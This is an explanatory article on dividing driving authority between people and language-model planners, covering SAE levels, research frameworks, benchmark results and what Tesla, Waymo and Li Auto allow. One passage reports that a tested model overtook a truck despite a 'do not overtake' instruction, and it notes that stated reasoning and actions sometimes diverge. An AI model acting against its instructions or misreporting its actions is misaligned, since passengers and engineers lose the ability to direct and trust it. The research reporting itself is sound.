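# Dividing control between people and language-model planners in vehicles

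## Who controls what in a car that takes spoken instructions

A language-model planner is driving software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn a person's words and a description of the scene into driving decisions. It lets someone say "take a left at the next light" or "drive more gently" and have the car act on it. The same person may also have a steering wheel, pedals and a screen, and input from any of these can conflict with the planner's plan. Dividing control means deciding in advance whose choice prevails, for which decisions, and when.

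Most language-model planners are still research systems, and many have driven only in simulators, but the two kinds of car they would go into are already on the road. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. It also runs the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercab passengers can use their voices to control climate and music, shop and send e-mail, according to Infobae's *Tesla activó un asistente de IA que hace compras y envía mensajes* (2026). In June 2026, Elon Musk promised that people in the supervised cars would be able to direct the driving itself by voice in about three months, according to Clubic's *Grok s'apprête à prendre davantage de place dans les Tesla*. Tesla began rolling out version 15 of the software in November, but driving by voice does not appear in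 the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

### From the microphone to the wheels

In *Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked through the left-turn request in the CARLA driving simulator, using text instructions. A real car also needs a microphone to pick up the voice and speech-recognition software to turn it into text.

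The language model then receives the sentence, a description of the scene (a red traffic light 5.52 meters ahead, a speed of 7.0 meters per second, no obstacles nearby), and a standing message that lists the functions the model may call. The model reasons in words (stop for the red light, wait for green, then turn) and writes a short Python program. The program checks the light, stops if it is red, announces what the car is doing, calls a function for turning left at the next intersection, and proceeds at the speed limit.

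The turning function in that program calls a motion planner, conventional software that computes the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. A controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, so the program never sets the steering angle itself. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same chain with several motion planners. Its language model writes a script that switches between the planners as feedback comes in from the road.

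Ma and colleagues give two reasons for not letting the language model steer: these models handle spatial coordinates and detailed motion commands badly, and they are slow. The delay matters in their example, where a car moving at 7.0 meters per second reaches the light in about 0.8 seconds. To stop before the light, it must immediately brake firmly, at roughly 4.4 meters per second squared. If the model needed one second to write its program and no other software were braking, the car would run the light before the program was finished.

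Some designs merge the middle of the chain into a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and text and outputs a path or control commands. This removes the hand-offs, but also the script, which Liu and colleagues value because an engineer can use it to trace an action back to the instruction.

A person can give input before the car acts on a request and while it is carrying out a plan. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi whose language model rewords every request as a single driving instruction, then waits for the passenger to confirm it before the car acts. While the plan is running, the person can speak again or use another form of input. Tesla drivers who wanted a different turn at a junction could sometimes influence the software by switching on the turn signal early, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能*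 (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk has also announced a feature that would let drivers send the car to a spot by pointing at it on the screen.

The wheel and pedals are at the bottom of the chain. Using them while the system is driving is an intervention, but it doesn't necessarily end the automation. In version 15 of Tesla's software, for example, pressing the accelerator cancels a slowdown for a speed camera. People can also give feedback after a maneuver, such as "the turning speed was too fast". Ma and colleagues present instructions and feedback as the two shared-autonomy features of their planner. An intervention takes effect faster than a sentence but carries much less information, so if someone brakes suddenly, the software has to infer what was wrong.

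### Who has to watch the road

The usual vocabulary for dividing control of a car comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The levels matter here mainly because they specify who has to pay attention.

At Levels 0 to 2 the person in the driver's seat does. That person is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, as SAE's own chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) puts it, and must constantly supervise. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task and the person may stop watching, but must be ready to take over when the car asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, so everyone inside is a passenger. (Level 4 works only under set conditions, such as one city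 center. Level 5 has no such limit.)

The level applies to the feature that is running, and a car may have several such features. Someone in the driver's seat is a passenger while a Level 4 freeway feature is on, and becomes the driver again at the exit. The level also reflects what the designer expects of the person, even if the person does something else, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. The level does not determine legal duties.

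Up to Level 3, the system releases control as soon as the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5, SAE International allows the system to delay, and allows designs that prevent occupants from taking over at all, reasoning that this may reduce the risk of a crash.

### Three people who may direct the car

The supervising driver sits in the driver's seat, must watch the road, and remains responsible while the system drives. Tesla's customers are in this position everywhere they use its supervised software. In China they must also keep their hands on the wheel, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026). Spoken instructions are a convenience for the supervising driver, who can steer if the car misunderstands.

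A passenger has no duty to drive and uses no driving controls. SAE International defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, but that definition is hard to apply to someone who can say "take a left at the next light". The request is partly a choice of route and partly a maneuver. SAE International leaves destinations and waypoints out of the driving task but includes planning maneuvers. Under its standard, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign does not become a remote driver, because the officer only supplies a condition that the system takes into account. By the same reasoning, a passenger who gives spoken instructions stays a passenger as long as the system judges the request and carries it out. The argument would be much weaker if the car simply obeyed.

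A remote operator is usually outside the car and may do either of two jobs with very different authority. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time and can overrule the automated system, while a remote assistant only advises the system as it keeps driving. In SAE International's examples, an assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks, or sees through the car's cameras that an object in the lane is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. Such advice can be worded almost exactly like a passenger's instruction, but the assistant responds to a help request from the car, whereas a passenger may speak at any time and may know nothing about the road ahead.

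### Sharing control and trading it

Shared autonomy is any arrangement in which a person and an automated system both influence the same task. It includes shared control, in which both act on the steering or speed at the same time, and traded control, in which they take turns driving.

Shared control of steering comes in two forms, which *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) sets side by side. In the haptic form, the driver and the controller both apply torque to the same steering wheel, and the resultant torque determines the steering angle. The driver can feel the machine pushing and push back. In the indirect form, only the driver turns the wheel, to an angle *u*<sub>D</sub>, and a computer transforms that angle before it reaches the vehicle:

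*u* = *g*(*x*, *u*<sub>D</sub>, *r*<sub>A</sub>)

Here *u* is the steering the car receives, *x* is the state of the vehicle, and *r*<sub>A</sub> is the automation's own objective. If *g* passes the driver's angle through unchanged, this is manual driving. If *u* does not depend on *u*<sub>D</sub>, the car is driving itself and turning the wheel has no effect. Between these extremes, the driver and the automation share control, and the driver may not be able to feel in the wheel how it is divided.

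The difficulty with traded control is the switch between driver and automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared traded control with haptic shared control and manual control in a simulator. Participants drove a rural road repeatedly under the three arrangements, and the automation controlled only steering so that speed would not affect the comparison.

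When a person and a machine share control, the system needs arbitration, which is a rule or model that chooses between their plans or merges them. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists arbitration as a core principle, along with inferring what the human intends and keeping the human as team leader.

A spoken instruction changes the car's plan while the car keeps driving itself, so it is not strictly shared or traded control. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can only give instructions.

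### Keeping the human in, or designing the human out

Engineers of self-driving cars long aimed for software that would navigate perfectly on its own, and Ma and colleagues observe that the human role in that work was "often minimized". This was understandable, because people are inattentive and hard to predict, and mixing them with automation has a poor record. Removing the person makes the engineering problem much better defined.

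The best-known argument against this in cars is Fridman's *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018). Fridman, then at MIT, held that driving is very difficult, that people are great at it, and that people and AI can be made to work together. The paper uses "shared autonomy" more narrowly than the definition above, for cars in which the driver keeps responsibility. It lists seven principles and contrasts each with the traditional approach.

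| Principle | What Fridman asks of the designer | Traditional approach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared autonomy | Keep the driver in the loop, and aware enough to stay in control | Leave the driver out and perfect mapping, perception and planning |
| Learn from data | Improve every component continually from driving data | Use machine learning mainly to interpret the scene |
| Human sensing | Track the driver's gaze, mental load and activity as rigorously as the road | Hardly sense the driver at all |
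| Shared perception-control | Use scene perception to inform the driver, above all about its limits | Treat the driver as an unpredictable disturbance |
| Deep personalization | Let each car grow to reflect its own driver | Make every car behave alike, so that people know what to expect |
| Imperfect by design | Show the system's flaws and uncertainty | Aim for perfection, and so avoid showing flaws |
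| System-level experience | Optimize safety and enjoyment of the whole | Optimize components one at a time |

Fridman's group proposed a shared-control car that would "solve the human-robot interaction problem perfectly and the perception-control problem imperfectly." A fully driverless car must handle the rarest one percent of situations, while a shared one can leave some of them to the driver, provided it can detect whether the driver is watching the road. The group's prototype estimated the driver's glance, mental load and activity 30 times a second, showed the driver what the software detected, and transferred control between driver and car by voice command and by torque on the steering wheel.

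Fridman thought it "far from a close case" that managing a person's trust and attention would be easier than solving driving outright. The paper describes the prototype but reports no trial of whether people drove more safely in it, so his confidence rests on argument. Events since then have not settled the matter in his favor, as both approaches are now in commercial use. By December 2026, Tesla had 1.7 million paying customers for its supervised system, and its driverless Model Y taxis were running around the clock in eight cities. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, reflects the older aim of solving driving outright.

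The sixth of the seven principles is probably the most useful for a car that takes instructions, because someone who can't tell how the car has interpreted an instruction has no good way to decide whether to correct it.

### From finding the object to following the order

Research on verbal commands to cars predates today's language models. For *Talk2Car*, Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues (2019) collected 11,959 written commands for street videos from Boston and Singapore. Paid workers could phrase the commands however they liked, as in "After that man in the blue top has passed, turn left". Given an image and a command, the software only had to find the one object the command referred to. It did not plan a path or drive. Even this was hard, partly because people make mistakes. For example, one command places the speaker's mother on the right when she is on the left.

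*Grounding Linguistic Commands to Navigable Regions* (2021) extended Talk2Car into a new dataset, Talk2Car-RegSeg. Its task is a step closer to driving, because the system must identify the area the car should head to instead of the object mentioned in the command. Both datasets are now part of the subject's history, although Talk2Car is still used as a test set, for instance in *Think Before You Drive* (2025).

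Starting in 2023, researchers put large language models into the planning itself, and the system of Ma and colleagues is one example. Unlike earlier software, these models could take an order nobody had anticipated and break it into steps. The car may still not do what the person meant. *doPlan* (Trivedi and Greer, 2026) gathered 5,154 passenger instructions tied to real driving, including requests that apply only later in the trip or take several stages to fulfill, and tested four driving models that accept language. The models reacted to the words, but not reliably in the direction the passenger had asked for.

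### Three ways to divide authority

A designer can divide authority by type of decision. The taxi in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* lets passengers ask it to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop, and makes every other decision itself. This division is easy to check, but passengers can't ask for a left turn, and a passenger who has spotted a child behind a parked van can only ask the taxi to drive more carefully or stop.

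Dividing authority by moment means that whoever is driving now decides, as in traded control. This works well for steering but badly for instructions, which can still apply long after they are given. Trivedi and Greer attach their instructions to stretches of driving that run to more than eight minutes. If the driver brakes halfway through and then hands control back, the car needs a way to determine whether the earlier instruction still applies.

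Authority can also depend on who is speaking, so that a supervising driver may order an overtake but a child in the back seat may not. The car then has to recognize voices and track whether the person in the driver's seat is currently a driver or a passenger. Real designs will combine these ways of dividing control, and where they overlap it will be unclear whose decision applies. For example, a passenger might ask for a left turn and the planner might choose when to make it, while the supervising driver, who has seen a cyclist, already has a foot on the brake.

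## Choosing which driving decisions the language model may make

The designer first decides what the language model may output. A model that can only enter a destination will rarely cause a crash, however badly it misunderstands a request, while one that outputs steering and braking can cause a crash within a second. Three other arrangements lie between these two. Broadly, giving the model more direct control lets a person ask for more but leaves less conventional software between the model's output and the wheels.

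| What the model may decide | A request it could carry out | What still checks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin functions and the destination | "Add a stop at the pharmacy" | The driving system, which plans every movement itself |
| A driving style, set once | "Drive gently" | The driving system, within limits that engineers fixed for each style |
| One maneuver at a time from a fixed list | "Overtake this truck" | The list, and the motion planner that carries out each maneuver |
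| A script that schedules motion planners | "Once there's a gap, move right and slow down" | The conditions in the script, and the motion planners |
| The path or the controls themselves | In principle, anything | Whatever the designer adds separately, such as emergency braking or a supervising driver |

### Destination and driving style

At the lowest level, the language model makes the car more convenient to use without changing how it drives. In December 2025 Tesla let drivers ask Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to add, remove or reorder stops during a trip, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025). If Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was on, the car then drove to them. A misheard address wastes time, but the driving system handles each junction just as it would if someone had typed the address.

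The more serious mistakes at this level involve money and privacy. Grok shops and sends e-mail through a robotaxi passenger's own accounts, so Tesla logs the passenger out at the end of the ride. Otherwise the next rider could see or continue the previous passenger's unfinished tasks, Infobae reports.

A destination can be more specific than an address. Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* (2026) describes a Tesla update, released in November 2026, that lets the driver choose whether the car finishes in a parking lot, on the street, in a driveway or at a drop-off point. The car remembers the choice for each destination. "Park in the driveway" is close to a driving instruction, but the driving system still works out how to get there.

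A language model that sets the driving style influences how the car moves but doesn't choose any particular movement. Liu and colleagues call this Mode I. The model sets parameters at startup, and they stay fixed. Given the instruction "Drive safely", it might raise the weight on safety in the controller's cost function, the formula that scores possible paths.

Suppose a path's cost is its risk times a safety weight, plus its delay, and the controller picks the path with the lowest cost. Following a van closely has a risk of 2 and a delay of 1, while hanging back has a risk of 1 and a delay of 2.5. With a safety weight of 1, the costs are 3 and 3.5, so the car follows closely. With a weight of 2, they are 5 and 4.5, so the car hangs back, and it will keep accepting extra delay to reduce risk in this way for the rest of the trip.

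The person only has to ask once, and engineers can test the permitted settings in advance. But a fixed setting can't express "get past this truck and then move back in", so Liu and colleagues consider Mode I unsuitable for instructions that need a sequence of maneuvers.

Choosing a driving style can also change more than the person expects. Tesla's speed profiles now include one called Sloth, which drives more slowly and chooses lanes more cautiously than the profile called Chill. The scroll wheel that selects the profile used to set an exact offset from the speed limit, according to Tesla Mag, so the driver now controls a set of behaviors instead of one number. In version 15, the software also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles, according to the release notes that Teslarati reproduced. If a language model could select the profile, a driver who said "I'm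 in a hurry" might get a car that both drove faster and monitored their attention less strictly.

### Choosing one maneuver at a time

A model that picks from a list of maneuvers can respond to what other cars do. It might start an overtake, then abandon it when a car approaches in the next lane. A motion planner still computes the path for whichever maneuver the model picks, so the model can't command a steering angle that no planner would produce. The model can still choose badly, for instance by moving into a lane that is about to end.

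The system has to consult the model repeatedly, which Liu and colleagues call Mode II. They define this mode by when the model makes decisions, so it also covers models that keep adjusting parameters or that output control signals directly. For their example of a model choosing from a fixed list, they adapted DiLu, an earlier language-model driver built for a simple highway simulator, to select a motion planner once a second. An overtake lasting 15 seconds would therefore take about 15 calls to the model.

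Each call to the language model takes computing time and may produce a different decision from the last. To help DiLu follow instructions, Liu and colleagues gave it a history of its own actions and surroundings with every call. It still failed to follow instructions occasionally and made redundant lane changes.

AsyncDriver, a 2024 design by Chen, Ding and colleagues, reduces the number of calls to the language model by running it less often than the planner, so the planner doesn't have to wait for it. The language model gives the planner learned features, which are numbers that encode the scene and the routing instruction, and the planner uses them to predict a path in real time. However, these features are hard for an engineer to read, unlike an instruction such as "change to the left lane".

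### Writing the whole plan as a script

The framework that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 is an attempt to react to traffic as Mode II does with only one call to the language model. They call this Mode III. It begins with a formal statement of the task, in which an instruction becomes an ordered sequence of behaviors *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *c*<sub>m</sub>. Each behavior has a set of states that count as completing it. The system earns a reward whenever it completes the next behavior in the sequence and nothing otherwise, and the goal is to maximize the expected total reward subject to

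P(*s*<sub>t</sub> ∈ *S*<sub>safe</sub> for all *t* ≤ *δ*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state at time *t*, *S*<sub>safe</sub> is the set of admissible states, *δ* is the time allowed for the task, and *ε* is the acceptable risk. Because safety is a constraint, not another reward, the system can't offset a dangerous maneuver by following the instruction more fully. Liu and colleagues don't solve the problem in this ideal form, and their tests count collisions instead of estimating *ε*.

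The framework splits the work into three parts. First, the language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and turns them into a sequence made from five "atomic" behaviors: lane keeping, left lane change, right lane change, accelerate and brake. The model can use only these five, though it may still choose the wrong one. From the scene description, it can rule out some options, such as a right lane change from the rightmost lane, and infer steps the passenger left out, such as changing lanes before pulling over.

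In the same call, the model writes a script that schedules a motion planner for each behavior and sets triggers for switching between behaviors. One trigger in the paper switches from deceleration to a right lane change when the gap exceeds 20 meters and certain other conditions hold. The script uses coroutines, pieces of code that can pause and resume, so it can wait for a gap without delaying the rest of the driving software.

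The third part is a fast loop that runs without the language model. A text description loses details such as the exact shape of the road, so the loop works directly from the car's perception data. The scheduler checks the triggers, and the active planner uses detected objects and a detailed map to compute a path by model predictive control. This method uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to find the best path over a short period ahead, recalculating it at each step with new data.

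The five behaviors can form 125 three-step sequences, before counting the triggers, and a new planner would add many more. None of the five is a turn at a junction, though, so "take a left at the next light" would need a change of route or an additional planner.

### "I feel unsafe"

In one of the paper's examples, a passenger says "I feel unsafe" without naming a maneuver. The language model responds with a left lane change, acceleration and lane keeping.

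Suppose the car is behind a truck with a loose load, and another car is coming up in the left lane. The language model writes a script whose first trigger requires a 20-meter gap on the left, so the car stays in its lane until the other car has passed and the gap opens. The scheduler then starts the lane-change planner, which keeps recomputing the path as the car moves across. If someone ahead brakes, the planner can react without waiting for the language model.

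Once the car is settled in the left lane, the scheduler marks the first behavior complete and switches to the acceleration planner. When the car is clear of the truck, the scheduler switches to lane keeping, and the instruction is finished with no further input from the language model after it wrote the script.

A single planner couldn't do this, because a lane change and an acceleration have different goals. The example also shows a kind of mistake that the fast loop can't catch. If the passenger felt unsafe because the car was already going too fast, accelerating past the truck would be the wrong response. Every planner could still do its part without a collision, because the planners check whether a movement is safe and have no information about whether the passenger wanted it.

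A script can also go out of date. If the truck takes the next exit while the car is still waiting for a gap, the lane change is no longer needed, but the car may make it anyway unless the script includes a trigger for the truck leaving. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system can respond only to events its triggers can describe, and they list as future work calling the language model again when needed.

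### What the tests found

To test the framework, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called POINT, which pairs 1,050 instructions with scenes in the nuPlan driving simulator. The simulator reconstructs streets and traffic from 1,300 hours of real driving. The tests are closed-loop, meaning the system's decisions move the car and change what happens next.

The team collected some real-world instructions, used commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to generate more, and screened all of them by hand. They told the models to write conversationally and avoid stating the intent outright. About 70% of the instructions involve risky sideways maneuvers such as lane changes, overtaking and pulling over.

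Only the three largest models, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, identified the intent of these instructions more than 85% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. Removing the description of traffic lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.86 to 0.78, which suggests many instructions depend on what is happening around the car.

The team then compared the framework with two other systems that follow instructions and four that only follow a route. Of the first two, DiLu++ is the adapted version of DiLu that selects a planner every second, and Diffusion-ES uses a language model to rewrite the objective for a path generator. Of the other four, LogReplay repeats a recorded human drive, IDM uses rules to follow the car ahead, PDM-Closed is a leading conventional planner, and DiLu+ is DiLu without the additions for instructions.

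| System | Instructions carried out | Scenarios without a collision | Time-to-collision score | Time in drivable area | Progress relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogReplay | – | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IDM | – | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| PDM-Closed | – | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DiLu+ | – | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Diffusion-ES | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
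| DiLu++ | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Liu and colleagues' framework | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

(Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speeds. A higher score means a larger margin. All seven systems scored at least 0.97 for keeping to the speed limit and driving in the right direction.)

The framework carried out 84% of instructions, a relative gain of 64% over DiLu++ and 200% over Diffusion-ES. It avoided collisions about as well as the best systems that took no instructions, but it made less progress along the planned route, partly because following a passenger's request sometimes means leaving that route.

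Most of the gain seems to come from scheduling. When the team allowed only one of the five planners at a time, the system carried out 12% to 18% of instructions. With the acceleration planner alone, it completed only 57% of scenarios without a collision.

Every system based on a language model received the same sequence of behaviors for each instruction and scene, so the comparison mainly measures how well each one carried out a plan. If the 84% doesn't include misunderstood instructions, a passenger would get the intended result less often, perhaps 72% of the time (0.86 × 0.84). Liu and colleagues built DiLu++ themselves, so the 64% gain depends partly on how well they built it.

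A collision in 1% of short scenarios would be far too many on a real road, but the simulator's collision rates don't translate directly into real crash rates. Even replayed human drives collided in 14% of scenarios, probably because a recording can't react when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the original.

In the latency test, the team added controlled delays to the language model's decisions. As the delay grew, the share of instructions carried out fell gradually, while the safety scores stayed stable. We would expect this from the design, because a late script may miss a gap in traffic, but the fast loop keeps braking and steering in the meantime. This result is probably the best evidence for keeping the language model from controlling the vehicle directly, at least while such models are slow.

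### The case for letting one model drive

LMDrive is a vision-language-action model that steers, accelerates and brakes in response to camera frames and navigation commands. AutoVLA, another such model, builds its path from a set of short, physically feasible movements.

The main argument for these models is that every hand-off between modules loses information. A text description of a street may leave out the hand signal or wet patch that mattered, and a later module can't recover it. Errors can also build up from one module to the next. A single network trained on images, language and driving together can use general knowledge from the internet when it chooses a path, and it isn't limited to the maneuvers an engineer listed. Liu and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that single-network designs reduce both information loss and the build-up of errors, and they want to add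 visual input to their own framework.

Slowness is becoming a weaker objection to letting language models make driving decisions. AdaThinkDrive saves time by reasoning before it plans only when the scene is complex enough. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Wang, Luo and colleagues at Nvidia reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. Their model reasons in words before producing a path, and in difficult cases it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path.

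Tesla's supervised system is evidence that a single network can drive at scale. Tesla says version 15 improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, though Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company doesn't give the baseline. But drivers can't yet direct that network by voice, so its record provides little evidence of how well such a network would follow spoken instructions.

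The main argument against direct control is that it can be hard to know why the car did something. These models often produce an explanation with the path, but it may not be a reliable check, because several studies cited by Liu and colleagues found that the stated reasoning and the action don't always match. In one of them, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues found that models controlling robot arms tended to ignore the language instruction completely. Although robot arms aren't cars, the result fits what Trivedi and Greer found with driving models and passengers' instructions.

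Training can reduce the mismatch between a model's reasoning and its actions. The Nvidia team rewarded their model for acting in line with its own reasoning, and its consistency score rose by 37%. But a passenger can't tell from a better average whether the explanation on the screen matches the turn the car is about to make. The mismatch also complicates approval under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, which encourages a decision chain that engineers can trace.

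A script is easier to trace because the car runs it, but the script doesn't show whether the language model had a good reason for writing those lines.

No one has settled the dispute with a direct comparison. nuPlan doesn't produce the camera views that a vision-language-action model needs, so POINT couldn't include one in its closed-loop tests, and its large gains are over other kinds of system. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A single network may well be the best way to drive a car, but it could still receive a person's request as a chosen speed profile or a target on the map instead of as raw words. That would keep most of the benefits of a single network while limiting the effect of a misunderstood request.

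Driverless taxis currently have the greatest need for limits on which driving decisions the language model may make, because nobody inside can brake if the model misreads a request. If the model controls the taxi directly, separate software needs to check the path before the taxi follows it.

### What companies allow

Waymo gives the language model in its driverless taxis almost no authority over driving. Riders in its new Ojai vehicles can ask Google's Gemini to change the temperature, tell them about a monument, or recommend a coffee shop. They can also request a pullover by voice, but Gemini doesn't otherwise control the vehicle's movement or routing and has no access to real-time driving data, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026).

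Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the assistant as "entirely" independent of the Waymo Driver, Waymo's driving system. Letting riders ask Gemini to pull over is a sensible exception, because a rider who feels ill needs a quick way to request a stop. The driving system can still find a safe place to stop, which Gemini could not do without driving data.

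Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, allows considerably more. Its cars accept spoken requests for individual maneuvers that change speed or lane. A supervising driver can steer or brake if the car changes lanes at a bad moment.

Tesla has given Grok more control in small steps. When Tesla added the chatbot to its cars in July 2025, Grok couldn't control anything, and an older version of Tesla's *Grok* support page says that Grok "does not issue commands to your vehicle". Tesla added navigation commands that December. In the summer of 2026, it added commands for phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox, according to Electrek (2026).

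Tesla has taken longer to let users direct the driving itself by voice. *This is when Tesla's FSD gets voice controls through Grok* (Vlad, 2026) reports that Musk first announced the plan in February 2026, and that the user he answered in June wanted to talk to the car as one would to an Uber driver, with requests such as "turn right here". In July another user asked to be able to send the car to "the white house on the left, just past that SUV". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it" and gave no date (Asianet Newsable, *TSLA Stock Slips*, 2026).

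The period of about three months that Musk had estimated ended in September. At the end of November, people still hoped Tesla's December holiday update would add control of the driving system through Grok, according to IT之家's *马斯克确认特斯拉 FSD v15 新功能一两周内到来*.

The planned feature for pointing at a spot on the screen may arrive first. Musk said in late November that it was one or two weeks away. The driver would still be responsible for supervising the car. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD’s Reality View will get a ‘point and go’ feature soon* (2026), the feature will probably be most useful for choosing an exact parking space, but it might also let a driver nudge the car around roadworks or toward a particular lane at a roundabout.

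At the time of Musk's announcement, the driving system chose the parking space itself. According to IT之家, a driver who wanted a different one had to drive into the lot manually, tap an arrow above an empty space and let the separate Autopark function take over. Pointing would make this workaround unnecessary, and it is less ambiguous than speech because a tap on the screen marks the spot without a description.

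TeslaMagz expects spoken control to start with parking, arrivals and other low-speed maneuvers, where mistakes are less dangerous. It also expects speech to be central in the Cybercab, whose passengers need a way to explain where to pick them up and drop them off.

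## Working out what the person is asking for

However much control the language model has, it first has to work out what the person meant. Suppose a passenger says "pull over behind the gray car after the crossing". A human taxi driver would understand this easily, but software has to solve several separate problems, and a mistake in any of them can lead to the wrong maneuver.

The software must find the gray car, and there may be two at the curb. It must decide when to act, because the vehicle should keep going until it has passed the crossing. It must separate the goal of stopping at the curb from the constraints of stopping behind that particular car and not before the crossing. The passenger leaves other constraints unsaid, such as not blocking a driveway. The software must also recognize when it has fulfilled the request, so that it doesn't drive off again while the passenger is getting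 out.

Each of these problems adds to the chance of a mistake. In *Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 on 1,099 commands from people in a car. For each command, the model had to answer eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the command might break traffic law. It answered 89% of the questions correctly but got all eight right for only 38% of the commands, roughly what independent errors would produce (0.89<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.39). Newer models make fewer mistakes, but with independent errors, a system that solved each of the four problems 95% of the time would still misunderstand nearly one request in five.

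### Which gray car?

Roy, Tandon and colleagues found that 84% of passengers' instructions in the doPlan dataset refer to a fixed feature such as a junction, a moving road user, or both. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, give much vaguer examples, such as "right here" and "over there", which may be clear to a human driver but ambiguous to a model. A camera that shows where the passenger is looking or pointing could help.

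Naming the exact destination doesn't guarantee success either. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, in a simulated parking lot. The instruction was to park in space B204 in one run and in B205, next to it, in another. The car drove more than 160 meters each time and parked in neither space.

### When to act, and when the request is finished

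If a passenger asks the car to pull over by a gray car after the crossing, the software has to store the request without acting on it yet. Roy and colleagues suggest treating each part of an instruction as pending, active, completed or invalidated. "Pull over" is pending until the car has passed the crossing, then active until the car has stopped. If the gray car drives away in the meantime, the software has to determine whether the passenger cared about that car or only mentioned it to point out a spot.

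To decide when a request is complete, You and colleagues wrote rules that a computer can check against the car's movements. For a named parking space, the default rule requires the car to be inside the outline to within 0.2 meters, at most 15 degrees out of line, and moving slower than 0.2 meters per second, for three seconds. For a request that covers a stretch of road, the car must comply from one end to the other, so it can't satisfy "keep to this speed" by stopping before it gets there.

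A rule for the gray car would require the taxi to pass the crossing first and then stop at the curb behind the car. An engineer writing the rule would also have to decide how far back still counts as "behind", which the passenger didn't specify.

### Misheard words and negation

Speech recognition adds its own errors. Greer and colleagues warn that a wrong transcription can change an instruction without the passenger knowing. Losing the word "don't" is especially bad, because "don't pull over here" becomes a sensible request to pull over.

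The closest test used typing errors instead of speech. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) ran two driving models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on the same routes in the CARLA simulator with original and altered instructions. One set of alterations introduced typos, odd capitals and changed punctuation. On short routes, LMDrive's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 70.4 to 56.0, while BEVDriver's barely changed. On the full set of routes, LMDrive scored higher with the errors (45.1) than without them (35.6). It's hard to see why typos would help, so some of these differences are probably noise.

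Vague instructions had a more consistent effect. When Hamid and colleagues replaced instructions such as "make a left turn" with "make a turn up ahead", both models scored lower on both sets of routes. This is unsurprising, since the models needed the missing direction to follow the route and could not ask for it.

A planner can fail to follow a negative instruction even when the transcription is perfect. When You et al. told Alpamayo 1.5, "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck," it overtook the truck, and its written output described completing the pass. In another scene with a slow vehicle, the same model passed or followed as instructed, so it can sometimes tell the two requests apart. You et al. recommend keeping an explicit record of the target, the current constraints and the conditions for completion, and using it every time the planner updates the path. They haven't tested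 this, but it would at least give conventional software a "stay behind the truck" rule to check.

### Passenger instructions on real streets

*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) tests whether freely worded instructions improve a planner's path through real scenes. The instructions come from doScenes, a dataset that adds them to recordings of drives in Boston and Singapore. Annotators watched each clip and wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to get the driving they saw.

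The planner was OpenEMMA, an open-source system that uses a model called LLaVA to process images from the front camera. LLaVA describes the scene, lists the important road users, estimates the car's intended movement, and then predicts ten steps of speed and curvature, which together give a path. The team added the passenger's words to the prompt, along with the rule "Always prioritize the passenger's instruction unless it is unsafe". If the instruction was unsafe, the model was to explain briefly and choose the safest alternative.

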